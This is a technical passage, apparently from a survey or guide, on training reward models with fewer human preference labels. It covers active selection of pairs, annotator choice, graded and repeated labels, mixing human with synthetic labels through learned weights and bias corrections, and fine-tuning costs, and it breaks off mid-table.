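Finding the batch with the largest determinant is impractical because there are too many possible batches. A common shortcut adds one pair at a time. If M is the total information so far, a new label multiplies the determinant by 1 + h, where

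h = p(1 − p) × zᵀ M⁻¹ z.

h is large when the outcome is uncertain and the existing labels provide little information about the direction of z. Shen, Sun and Ton use a faster approximation that ranks the whole pool once, by how quickly the determinant rises with the weight on each pair. This approximation does not update M after each choice, so it can select several nearly identical comparisons.

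When there are fewer labels than features, the determinant of M is zero and M has no inverse. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to M fixes this, and has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. The probabilities p must also come from the current reward model, so the choices in early rounds depend on poor estimates.

### D-optimal selection in experiments

Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight rules for choosing which comparisons to label on two datasets, the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with answers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The rules included entropy, the largest predicted score gap, and two versions of D-optimal selection, one of which accounts for the information in earlier labels. They tested each reward model by how well it ranked 500 answers to the same prompt and by the quality of its top choice. The two D-optimal versions did best,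 varied least between runs, and improved with smaller batches, which allow more frequent retraining.

Shen, Sun and Ton then allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. In most cases every rule needed fewer labels, and the entropy rule improved the most. Such comparisons could also determine how scores compare between prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt cannot do. However, all the labels came from an existing reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt on a single scale. A person may have no sensible way to judge whether a recipe is better than a sonnet. The researchers acknowledge that their approach assumes a common scale. It seems safest for prompts that are variations on the same request.

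Later work suggests that D-optimal selection is good but not the best available method. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward heads on a frozen Gemma 2 backbone in batches of 50 labels and used them to pick the best of eight answers. Its own method beat both D-optimal selection and another baseline, selective sampling, but its margin over D-optimal selection was smaller.

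### Choosing the annotator as well

Annotators differ in reliability, so the same pair can be worth more when one person labels it than when another does. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together. They give each annotator a reliability β for each topic and set

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × score gap).

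The information in a label becomes β² × p(1 − p) × z zᵀ, and the program picks the pair and annotator that together raise the determinant most.

Liu and colleagues prove that a less reliable annotator can be more informative than a more reliable one. On a pair with a score gap of 3, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better answer 95% of the time, and the factor β² × p(1 − p) is 0.045. An annotator with β = 2 picks it 99.8% of the time, and the factor is only 0.010. The first annotator's occasional mistakes help show how large the gap is, but the second almost never makes any. This advantage applies only to estimating the size of the gap, and the more reliable annotator is always the right choice for finding out which answer is better.

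In a simulation with five features and 1,000 labels, the average error in the weights was 3.30 with random selection, 2.16 when choosing only the annotators, 1.48 when choosing only the pairs, and 1.25 when choosing both jointly.

The gains were much smaller with real people's preferences. The researchers used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and grouped the annotators into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics. They trained a linear head on 3,072 features from Gemma 7B with a budget of 5,000 labels. Each reward model then picked the best of two to four answers that people had already scored.

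| Selection method | Average human score, batches of 50 | Average human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |

D-optimal selection of pairs alone did worse than random selection at both batch sizes. One possible reason is that the program picks the top 50 or 100 pairs before it updates the information matrix, so a batch may contain many similar pairs. Human choices may also fit the assumed model less well than the labels in Shen, Sun and Ton's experiments, which came from a reward model. Joint selection did best, but it needs reliability estimates from earlier preference data, and the budget of 5,000 apparently excludes the labels used for those estimates. A team with three annotators and no earlier data would gain little from it.

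### When random selection is enough

Other experiments also found that active selection can fail to beat random choice. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), researchers trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new answers for labelling. Picking uncertain prompts and then filtering pairs by score margin brought little or no benefit. The researchers suggest that the policy's own answers were already varied enough and that the pretrained models needed little guidance. They tested only one active rule and trained policies directly, so the result does not rule out gains from active selection when training a reward model.

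The benefit of active selection also depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection using several ways of estimating uncertainty. Active selection clearly beat random selection with an ensemble, which measures how much several models disagree, and with the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss. It failed with dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the output changes. With the paper's own method, active selection only matched random selection.

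Active selection has succeeded most clearly with process reward models, a different kind of scorer that grades each step of a solution. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) drew 256,000 examples from an actively selected set and the same number at random from the full pool of more than a million. With the same annotator labelling both sets, the model trained on the selected examples was consistently better at finding errors in mathematical solutions. Long solutions often contain many obviously correct steps, so active selection may avoid more wasted labelling here than it would with ordinary pairs.

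The best rule can also change with the budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that its tournament-style method, Swiss InfoGain, gave better annotations when labels were scarce. With an almost unlimited budget, a method that counts wins across many comparisons ranked the items more reliably than random pairing.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons of selection rules. Thirty open models from 12 families each answered every prompt in UltraFeedback. An ensemble of small networks on a shared frozen backbone then scored each answer, using the average of the networks' scores as the estimate and their spread as its uncertainty. The program then selected one pair of answers per prompt for labelling.

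Three of the rules come from the dueling-bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses two options and observes only which one wins. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws two random sets of plausible scores and takes the best answer from each. MaxMinLCB looks for an answer that is likely to beat all the others, then pairs it with the answer most likely to beat it. DTS and MaxMinLCB are good at finding the best answer, so they often pair two strong ones.

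The two new rules look for a large difference in quality instead. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) also draws two sets of plausible scores, but takes the best answer from one and the worst from the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible:

optimistic gap = estimated gap + β × (uncertainty of A + uncertainty of B).

With β = 1, a pair with an estimated gap of 1 and a total uncertainty of 3 ranks above a pair with a gap of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5. DeltaUCB therefore still explores answers for which the ensemble's reward estimates are uncertain.

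A large language model supplied all the labels. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one. The researchers trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on each resulting dataset, and separately trained a policy with DPO. Both started from the same 8B model.

| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four benchmarks |
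|---|---|---|---|
| No training on pairs | – | 29.0 | 50.6 |
| Random | 2 | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| DTS | 2 | 51.4 | 52.9 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| DRTS | 2 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 39.0 | 64.3 |

DeltaUCB improved the reward model by 6.1 points over random selection, and DRTS by 3.4. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points on this benchmark as noise, so InfoMax was no better than random. For policies, the new rules beat random selection by 7 to 8 points, mostly because of two of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. On grade-school mathematics and instruction following, DeltaUCB was within two points of random selection.

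The figure of one-sixth of the annotations comes from policies, which did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules than on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. On two other sets of prompts, including Skywork's, the original curated pairs produced better reward models than pairs chosen by any of the active rules.

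Saving labels this way uses more compute. Labelling 10,000 pairs requires generating 300,000 answers, which the researchers acknowledge is computationally demanding. Using more compute to save labels makes sense when experts charge by the hour, but much less sense when an LLM judge provides the labels.

For teams that train with DPO, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also proposes generating many answers and labelling only some of the possible pairs, chosen by their expected effect on the final policy.

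### Moderate or large gaps?

The Fisher information is highest at moderate score gaps, yet the two best practical rules in ActiveUltraFeedback are designed to select pairs with large gaps. But in Shen, Sun and Ton's experiments, choosing the largest predicted gap did worse than D-optimal selection. Differences between the experiments partly explain the conflicting results.

The Fisher information measures how precisely the labels determine the reward model's weights, including the size of every score gap. Benchmarks test only whether the model puts answers in the right order, and a clear pair can teach that order with less risk of a wrong label. The Fisher information formula also assumes that labelling errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge has a consistent bias on close pairs, such as a preference for longer answers, labelling more close pairs will teach the reward model that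 bias.

The pools of answers also differed. Shen, Sun and Ton compared ten answers from a single model, while Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 models of very different strengths. A large gap between answers from different models may come with large differences in many features, which makes the comparison more informative. Choosing the largest gap also ignores uncertainty, whereas DeltaUCB adds uncertainty to the gap.

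A large gap is not enough by itself. Always pairing an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety. A reward model trained on such pairs could do well in training just by recognising which model wrote each answer. They did not test D-optimal selection, so it is unclear whether DeltaUCB would beat it on the same pool. For a small team with varied answers, the evidence for DeltaUCB is stronger, but it rests on an LLM judge's labels.

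### How best-of-N pairs change the scores

Best-of-N pairs, described earlier, are a simpler way to get large gaps. They also change the reward that the model learns, as Pukdee and colleagues show. Let F be an answer's percentile, the share of generated answers that are no better than it. The answer wins a group of N only if the other N − 1 are all worse, which has a probability of about F^(N−1). If the losing answer is an independent random draw, the reward model learns the logarithm of how much more often an answer appears as a winner than as a loser:

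learned score ≈ (N − 1) × log F + a constant for the prompt.

The ranking is still correct, but the gaps now depend on N and on the other answers. With N = 4, the learned gap between answers at the 90th and 70th percentiles is 3 × log(0.9/0.7) = 0.75. Between the 30th and 10th percentiles it is 3 × log(0.3/0.1) = 3.3. The scores therefore exaggerate differences among bad answers and understate differences among good ones, and the differences among good answers matter most for a strong policy.

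Pairing the best answer with the worst spaces the scores more evenly. The learned score is then about (N − 1) × log(F / (1 − F)), and both gaps in the example become 4.05. In tests on UltraFeedback prompts, best-against-worst pairs gave higher accuracy than best-against-random pairs when there were few pairs, and about the same accuracy when there were many.

Both formulas approximate the usual procedure, which takes the loser from the same group as the winner. Under that procedure, the better answer always wins if the labels are correct, so nothing in the data limits the gap between their scores and a flexible model can keep widening it. Either way, the scores no longer show how often people would prefer one answer to the other. A team that moves from N = 2 to N = 16 should recalibrate the scores or choose the KL penalty again, because the same penalty would let the policy move much further.

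The mix of generated answers also matters because, as Pukdee and colleagues show, the learned reward gap between two answers grows with the share of generated answers that fall between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose when they generated more answers of fairly low quality, which help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, and fell when they generated more high-quality answers. For mathematics, adding top-scoring solutions lowered accuracy because the useful comparisons were between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones.

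### Asking how much better

Many annotators can say whether an answer is slightly or much better, and this grade can carry more information than a choice of winner. The usual ways of using grades require hand-picked numbers. Llama 2 required larger margins for stronger preferences, and HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss on each pair by one, two or three, depending on the grade. Other methods turn each grade into a target probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better".

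*Beyond Binary Preferences* instead learns thresholds that divide the range of possible margins into one interval per grade, and trains them together with the reward model. If "slightly better" covers margins from 0.5 to 1.5, a pair with a predicted margin of 1 receives that grade with probability σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.24.

The researchers trained three backbones on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 separately. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best RewardBench average in three of the six cases, and one of the older methods did in each of the other three. With Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, the new method made 282 ranking errors with an average margin of 0.5, compared with 433 errors and an average margin of 3.8 for plain Bradley–Terry training. The smaller margin may partly reflect a smaller scale of scores, since the new method penalises large thresholds and plain training can keep inflating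 its margins over eight passes through the data.

The noise tests described earlier suggest that annotators do not need to agree exactly on what "slightly" means. Moving between 25% and 100% of the grades by one step produced RewardBench scores of 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades.

### Agreement and response times

*ResponseRank* uses signs of preference strength that may already exist in the data, such as how quickly an annotator decided or how many annotators agreed. These signs are hard to compare across people because some annotators are always fast. The method therefore sorts comparisons by these signs only within a group, such as those labelled by one person, and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the stronger preferences.

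Suppose a group contains two comparisons with margins m₁ and m₂, and the first preference appears stronger. The loss is the negative logarithm of

e^(m₁) / (e^(m₁) + e^(m₂) + 1) × e^(m₂) / (e^(m₂) + 1).

The first fraction rewards the model for giving the stronger preference the larger margin. The 1 in each denominator stands for a margin of zero, so the loss also pushes both margins above zero. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

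The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair. Using agreement between annotators, the signal that gave the 30% reduction in pairs mentioned earlier, raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

Response times did not help on MultiPref. In simulations where times did reflect preference strength, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have hidden the link between speed and confidence. Times cost nothing to record, but they are not a reliable way to reduce a labelling budget.

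The method uses 30% fewer pairs but needs more labels in total. Labelling 700 pairs four times each takes 2,800 judgements, while labelling 1,000 pairs once each takes 1,000. The method is therefore useful when a team already has repeated labels, but it is a poor reason to buy them.

### When to buy a second label

For training, labeling a new pair usually helps more than labeling an old one again. If a team can afford 10,000 labels and one in five is wrong, labeling 10,000 pairs once gives as much information as 3,600 clean pairs, by the (1 − 2ε)² rule, where ε is the error rate. If the team instead labels 5,000 pairs twice and keeps those on which both annotators agree, 3,400 pairs remain. About 6% of their labels are wrong, so they give only as much information as about 2,650 clean pairs.

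The determinant leads to the same conclusion. If the first label on a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + h, an identical second label multiplies it by 1 + h/(1 + h). With h = 1, the first label doubles the determinant and the second increases it by half. Labelling a new pair is better unless its own h is below the first pair's h/(1 + h), which can happen when the pool is small or the remaining pairs resemble those already labelled.

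Second labels are more valuable on pairs whose first label is suspect. If the second label replaces the first and is wrong at the average rate ε, then by the same rule it is more useful than a label on a new pair when more than 0.25 + ε/2 of the suspect labels are wrong. This is the threshold given earlier for dropping a group of pairs. At ε = 0.2 it is 35%, and some filters find groups with error rates well above that. If the suspect pairs are also hard to judge, the second annotator will make more mistakes too, so these pairs should go to someone more careful or with more time.

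It is also worth paying for a second label on a small random sample of pairs, because this shows how noisy the other labels are. If two annotators agree on a share a of the pairs, each label is worth (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1 of a clean label, where ε is the error rate. Agreement of 68% means that each is worth 0.36 of a clean label. With 200 double-labelled pairs, that result would put the error rate between about 15% and 26%, counting real disagreement as error. This is precise enough to choose between buying more pairs and improving the instructions.

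## Combining scarce human labels with cheap labels from models

Having a language model label pairs can cut the price of a pair by more than 99%, while choosing pairs well saves a modest share of the labelling budget. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one, for which models write the conversation and pick the winner, costs $0.0102. $1,000 therefore buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

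A few human labels can correct some of the bias in synthetic ones, but usually only if training treats them differently from the rest.

### Where the prices come from

The human price covers only annotators' pay and comes from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Careful annotation like that behind HelpSteer2 would probably cost more. Banerjee and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they varied the price from $1.00 to $1.60, a narrow range.

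Almost 99% of the synthetic price pays for judging. An 8B model wrote the conversations for about $16 in total, while judging them cost $1,053, because Qwen3 32B compared each pair 32 times and the majority decided the label. (Judging each pair afresh also avoids the weakness to swapped choices that Wu found in some judges.)

A single vote agreed with the majority 91.9% of the time on average. If the majority is right, a single-vote label carries about 70% as much information as a majority label under the (1 − 2ε)² rule. It would cost less than a twentieth as much at the same rates, so a small team should probably buy fewer votes per pair.

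### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference pairs and compared the resulting policies. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the winning answers and then applied DPO, using LoRA in both stages. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the policies' answers with reference answers on 2,048 held-out prompts.

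| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

Most of the benefit from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which win rates levelled off or fell. At $1,000 of spending, Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suggest that pairs from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information.

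Human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 made little difference at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data, and small amounts of it harmed Qwen, whose win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% with 230 pairs and recovered only with about 6,000.

Human data also varied in quality. Training with pairs from SHP, whose labels come from Reddit scores, left all three models with lower win rates on helpfulness than before training. SHP still did worse than HelpSteer3 after its pairs were restricted by topic and to those with a clear difference in score.

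These experiments trained policies, so they may overstate the advantage of synthetic data for reward models. A reward model only has to learn which answer is better, but a base model trained as a policy has to use the winning answers to learn how an assistant writes, and 98,000 examples are far better for that than 769.

The LLM judge may also share some preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 66% to 78% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarisation. Each figure comes from only 50 comparisons. The generator was small, and a stronger one might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

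### Mixing the two sources

Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between the sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs cost so much less that, for helpfulness, the 95% split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones. Even with 99% spent on human data, synthetic pairs outnumber human ones by about 1.3 to 1.

In nearly every case, mixing human and synthetic data did worse on average than using the better of the two alone. Llama's win rate on summarisation was 52% to 56% with mixed data, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone.

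This probably happened because adding the synthetic pairs changed what the model learned. Having fewer human pairs cannot explain much of it, because the 99% split drops only 100 of the 10,000. The two sources differ in their prompts, writing style and how the winner was chosen, yet ordinary training weights every pair equally. With 500 human pairs and 50,000 synthetic ones, the human labels make up only about 1% of the training data, so they barely reduce any bias in the synthetic labels.

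### Learning a weight for each pair

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each training pair its own weight:

weighted loss = w₁ × loss on pair 1 + w₂ × loss on pair 2 + …

A small set of trusted pairs, held out from the reward model's training, determines the weights. The program measures the trained model's loss on these pairs, called the trusted loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

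A single training step shows how this works. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on pair i, η the learning rate, and G the gradient of the trusted loss after the step. The step moves the model's parameters by −η × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …), so a small increase in wᵢ changes the trusted loss at the rate

−η × (gᵢ · G).

The weight of pair i should rise if gᵢ · G is positive, because training on the pair then also lowers the trusted loss, and fall if gᵢ · G is negative. For example, if the trusted pairs favour correct answers over long, wrong ones, a pair whose label favours the long, wrong answer pushes the parameters the other way, so it loses weight.

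The calculation is harder over many steps, because changing an early weight also changes every later gradient. The derivative of the trusted loss through a whole stretch of training is called the metagradient. Driss and colleagues compute it exactly by replaying the training steps. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Set every weight to 1 and start from an untrained reward head on a pretrained backbone.
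2. Train on the weighted loss for one segment, typically a tenth of a pass over the data.
3. Measure the trusted loss and compute its metagradient through that segment.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that helped and lower the weights of pairs that hurt, but never below zero.
5. Continue with the next segment. At the end of the pass, reset the reward model, keep the weights, and start again.

In some experiments, each update moved a pair's weight by 0.1. Each pair appears in only one segment per pass, so a harmful pair's weight would need ten passes to fall from 1 to 0. Segments also have to span more than a few training steps, because looking only one or a few steps ahead, as earlier methods did, made the results significantly worse.

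*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, learned weights can recover the result that DPO would reach on clean labels. The proof assumes a clean trusted set, and the ideal weights depend on quantities that are unknown in practice.

### What weighting achieved

Driss and colleagues trained reward models with a Qwen2.5 0.5B backbone on up to 155,577 votes from Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots' answers. In one experiment, the trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or selected for mathematical correctness. They tested the models on another 6,796 pairs.

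Unweighted training on all the votes gave a test loss of 0.663, little better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5. Weighting reduced the loss to 0.557. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the labelled winner rose from about 52% to 57%. Because loss depends on the size of the margins as well as the rankings, part of the gain may come from better-sized margins rather than more correct rankings.

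Weighting also beat methods that estimate each pair's influence on the trusted loss and discard the least helpful pairs. Its test loss in that comparison was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best of these methods. Discarding most of the data was risky. When TracIn, another of these methods, kept only a tenth of the pairs, the shorter answer was the labelled winner in 80.6% of them, compared with 40.3% in the full set. The reward model trained on those pairs had a test loss of 1.739, far worse than guessing.

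To test how well weighting handles bad data, the researchers added 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as bot-made or adversarial to sets of 10,000 to 100,000 human votes. This time they used 3,000 expert-level Arena pairs as the trusted set. The flagged pairs harmed ordinary training most when there were few human votes. Weighting restored performance in almost every case, and the flagged pairs lost weight as training continued.

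The most relevant test combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini labels agreed with the original votes 68% of the time, not far below how often human annotators agreed with each other in some earlier datasets.

Without weights, the human votes alone gave the lowest test loss. The mixture did better than the Gemini labels alone, which did poorly. With weights, the Gemini labels alone came much closer to the human votes, and the mixture did best of all.

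The trusted measure can differ from the training loss. In another experiment, the goal was to rank chatbots by their average reward in the same order as Arena's users did. Choosing weights to improve this ranking raised its correlation with the users' ranking from 0.54 to 0.63, while training directly on the ranking lowered it to 0.33.

### Reusing the weights

One weight per pair becomes unwieldy for a large dataset and cannot be applied to new pairs. Driss and colleagues therefore also tried a formula that computes the weight from the text:

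weight = log(1 + e^(a · φ + b)).

Here φ contains embeddings of the prompt and both answers, 4,608 numbers in total. The program learns the 4,608 entries of the vector a and the number b, instead of about 45,000 separate weights. The two methods had similar test losses. The formula can give less weight to whole types of prompt or answer, but it is probably worse at detecting an annotator's random misclicks.

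The team also used weights learned with the 0.5B backbone, without changing them, to train reward models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one pass. Both the individual weights and the formula improved on unweighted training at every size. The formula, learned on a base of 45,000 human votes, also helped when the team applied it to all 155,577. Developers can therefore learn the weights once on a small backbone and then train a larger one with the usual amount of compute.

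### Should trusted pairs go into training?

Trusted pairs could be used as training data instead of to set weights. Driss and colleagues started with 33,000 human votes and added between about 1,700 and 6,796 trusted STEM pairs. They compared training on all the trusted pairs, using all of them to set weights, and using 250 to set weights and the rest for training.

The split with 250 pairs gave the lowest test loss at every size, and it beat ordinary training even though it trained on fewer trusted pairs. This is encouraging for a small team, because 250 pairs cost $325 at Banerjee's price. However, the smallest total tested was about 1,700 trusted pairs, so the best split for a team with only 500 is unknown.

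### DORM: weighting whole datasets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, use a related method with two stages. The first estimates how useful each example is by running the reward model several times with dropout. If u is the variance of the predictions and q measures how far their average lies from the label, the starting weight is

w = e^(u − γq),

where γ sets the penalty for disagreement. An example gets a high weight if the model is unsure about it, and a low one if the model confidently contradicts its label.

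The second stage adjusts the weights using a validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. To avoid differentiating through training, DORM keeps two copies of the reward model. One trains only on the weighted data, and the other also trains on the validation set. If a set of examples has a higher loss under the second copy than under the first, DORM lowers the set's weight, because fitting the validation labels has made those examples harder to fit.

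Zhang and colleagues trained a 12B model on 50,000 examples from five datasets, including HelpSteer2. The examples carried ratings on several qualities, so the model learned to predict ratings and did not use the Bradley–Terry loss. With 3,500 validation examples, both stages contributed:

| Method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.3% |
| Starting weights only | 86.4% |
| Learned weights only | 89.1% |
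| Both stages | 90.2% |

The first two methods also trained on the validation examples, so DORM's advantage did not come from having more labels. With 5,000 validation examples, DORM scored 90.5%, about the same as an 8B model trained on more than ten times as much data. Careful curation can produce higher scores. Zhang and colleagues note that two 8B models trained on a cleaned set of 80,000 pairs reached 93.1%.

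For efficiency, DORM gives each dataset a single weight, so it mainly learned how much to rely on each of the five datasets. The weight for HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while the weight for OffsetBias, a dataset meant to reduce judges' biases, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Judging by their sizes, the validation sets seem to have drawn equally on all five datasets. If so, they were no cleaner than the training data.

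DORM was also somewhat more robust to flipped labels than ordinary training. On a 3B model, its lead grew from 2.7 points with no flips to 3.6 points when the researchers flipped 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels. The lead may have grown so little because DORM weights whole datasets, so it cannot give the flipped examples less weight than the others in the same dataset.

### Why the findings on mixing differ

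The two studies of mixing agree more than they seem to. Neither found that an unweighted mixture beat the better of its two sources. The mixture of human and Gemini labels beat both sources only after weighting, and Banerjee and colleagues did not try weighting.

The mixtures also differed in where their text came from. Gemini relabelled prompts and answers from Arena, so its pairs contained the same kind of text as the human-labelled pairs. Banerjee's synthetic pairs had new prompts and answers written by an 8B model, and the policies learned to imitate those answers. Weighting can reduce the influence of such pairs without improving their text.

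Driss and colleagues added Gemini labels to a fixed set of 45,000 human votes. At $1.30 each, those votes would cost $58,500, so the result does not show that a mixture is the best use of $1,000.

Unweighted mixing can still help on other tasks. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) compared training sets of 5,000 examples that were either purely synthetic or included 125 human examples. Including the human examples reliably improved models for fact verification and question answering, but neither task involves preferences.

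### Correcting the average error

Human labels can also correct synthetic ones without a weight for every pair. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, have an AI judge label every pair, including those that people have labelled. The gap between the two losses on the human-labelled pairs estimates the judge's average error:

corrected loss = AI-label loss on the large set − (AI-label loss − human-label loss on the human set).

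Suppose a reward model's loss is 0.60 on 50,000 AI-labelled pairs. On 500 human-labelled pairs, its loss is 0.58 with the AI labels and 0.66 with the human ones. The corrected loss is 0.60 − (0.58 − 0.66) = 0.68. Training recomputes this correction as the model changes, so the model can no longer lower its loss by copying the AI judge's average bias. If the two sets contain answers from different models, the human-labelled pairs also need weights to account for the difference.

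Xia and colleagues tested this by using DPO to train a policy to write positive film reviews. The resulting policy beat the starting model 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for training on an unweighted mixture and 96.1% for training on all the true labels. They simulated the AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the true ones, and then restored the true label on a fifth of the pairs. Random flips do not include a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, and a fifth is a generous share of trusted labels.

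With few human labels, the correction itself becomes noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that adding AI labels cannot remove this noise, because a full correction has an error that shrinks only as the number of human labels grows. They therefore apply only part of the correction. When AI labels are plentiful, the best fraction is approximately

a = n / (n + S/B²),

where n is the number of human labels used for the estimate and B is the size of the AI labels' bias. S measures the variation in the human-label gradients that the AI labels do not explain. If S/B² is 1,000, the best fraction is 0.09 with 100 human labels, 0.33 with 500 and 0.83 with 5,000.

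The formula may also explain why Banerjee's human data became competitive only at a large budget. The noise in human labels does more harm than the bias in synthetic ones until there are enough human labels. Since S and B are unknown, the program adjusts the fraction during training. For reward models and DPO, this takes one extra backward pass over the human-labelled pairs. Frankel and colleagues report better results than with earlier corrections when human labels are scarce.

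### Spending human labels on likely mistakes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses people to correct the pairs that a language model probably mislabelled. The language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by the reward model's margin. It keeps the labels with large positive margins, flips those with strongly negative ones, and sends some of the doubtful pairs in between to people. The next reward model trains on the corrected data, and the cycle repeats.

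On HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, this method matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. It depends on the language model labelling the easy pairs correctly. If the model has a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the wrong labels will have large positive margins. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the confident pairs to catch such errors, but they sample less than 0.1% of the data, and a small team should check more.

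### What weighting requires

Weighting requires trusted pairs that resemble the intended use, and it can overfit to them. When Driss and colleagues used the 3,000 expert pairs to weight all 155,577 votes, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the loss on the expert pairs. They used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop. At $1.30 each, 250 pairs for setting weights and 100 for deciding when to stop would cost $455, not including the labels needed for the final test.

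Weighting takes a moderate amount of compute with a small backbone. It took 48.8 GPU-hours on 40,000 pairs and 58.3 on 77,000, and achieved a better trade-off between loss and compute than the other methods tested. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $100 to $120, less than the price of 100 human-labeled pairs. DORM increased the time for each pass over the data from 2.4 to 3.5 hours, and training its 12B model took about 166 GPU-hours in total.

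Metagradients also need specialised code. With only two or three sources of labels, a team can get part of the benefit by trying a few weights for each source, training a small reward model with each combination, and comparing the models on the trusted pairs. Like DORM, this method weights whole datasets, and it needs only ordinary training runs.

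## Building on what a pretrained language model already knows

Besides using weighting and correction to get more out of cheap labels, a team can reduce the number of labels it needs by starting from a pretrained language model, which already represents many of the differences between good and bad answers. A few hundred labels may be enough to show which of those differences matter to the intended users. Some methods use no preference labels, but it is less clear what their scores measure.

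### What each method trains and stores

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the backbone, LoRA trains only small added matrices, and a third option trains only the reward head. A linear probe has the same form as a reward head, but it is trained on activations saved from a single run of the backbone over the data. These activations can come from any layer.

LLaMA 7B has 6.7 billion weights, 32 layers and activation vectors with 4,096 entries. LoRA of rank 16 represents the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix as the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 weights. Each layer has four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in its attention block, so applying LoRA to all of them uses 131,072 × 4 × 32, or 16.8 million, weights.

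| Method | Weights trained | Memory for training | Saved file | GPU time, 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 billion | 107 GB | 13 GB | 54 minutes per pass |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.8 million | 14 GB | 34 MB | 36 minutes per pass |
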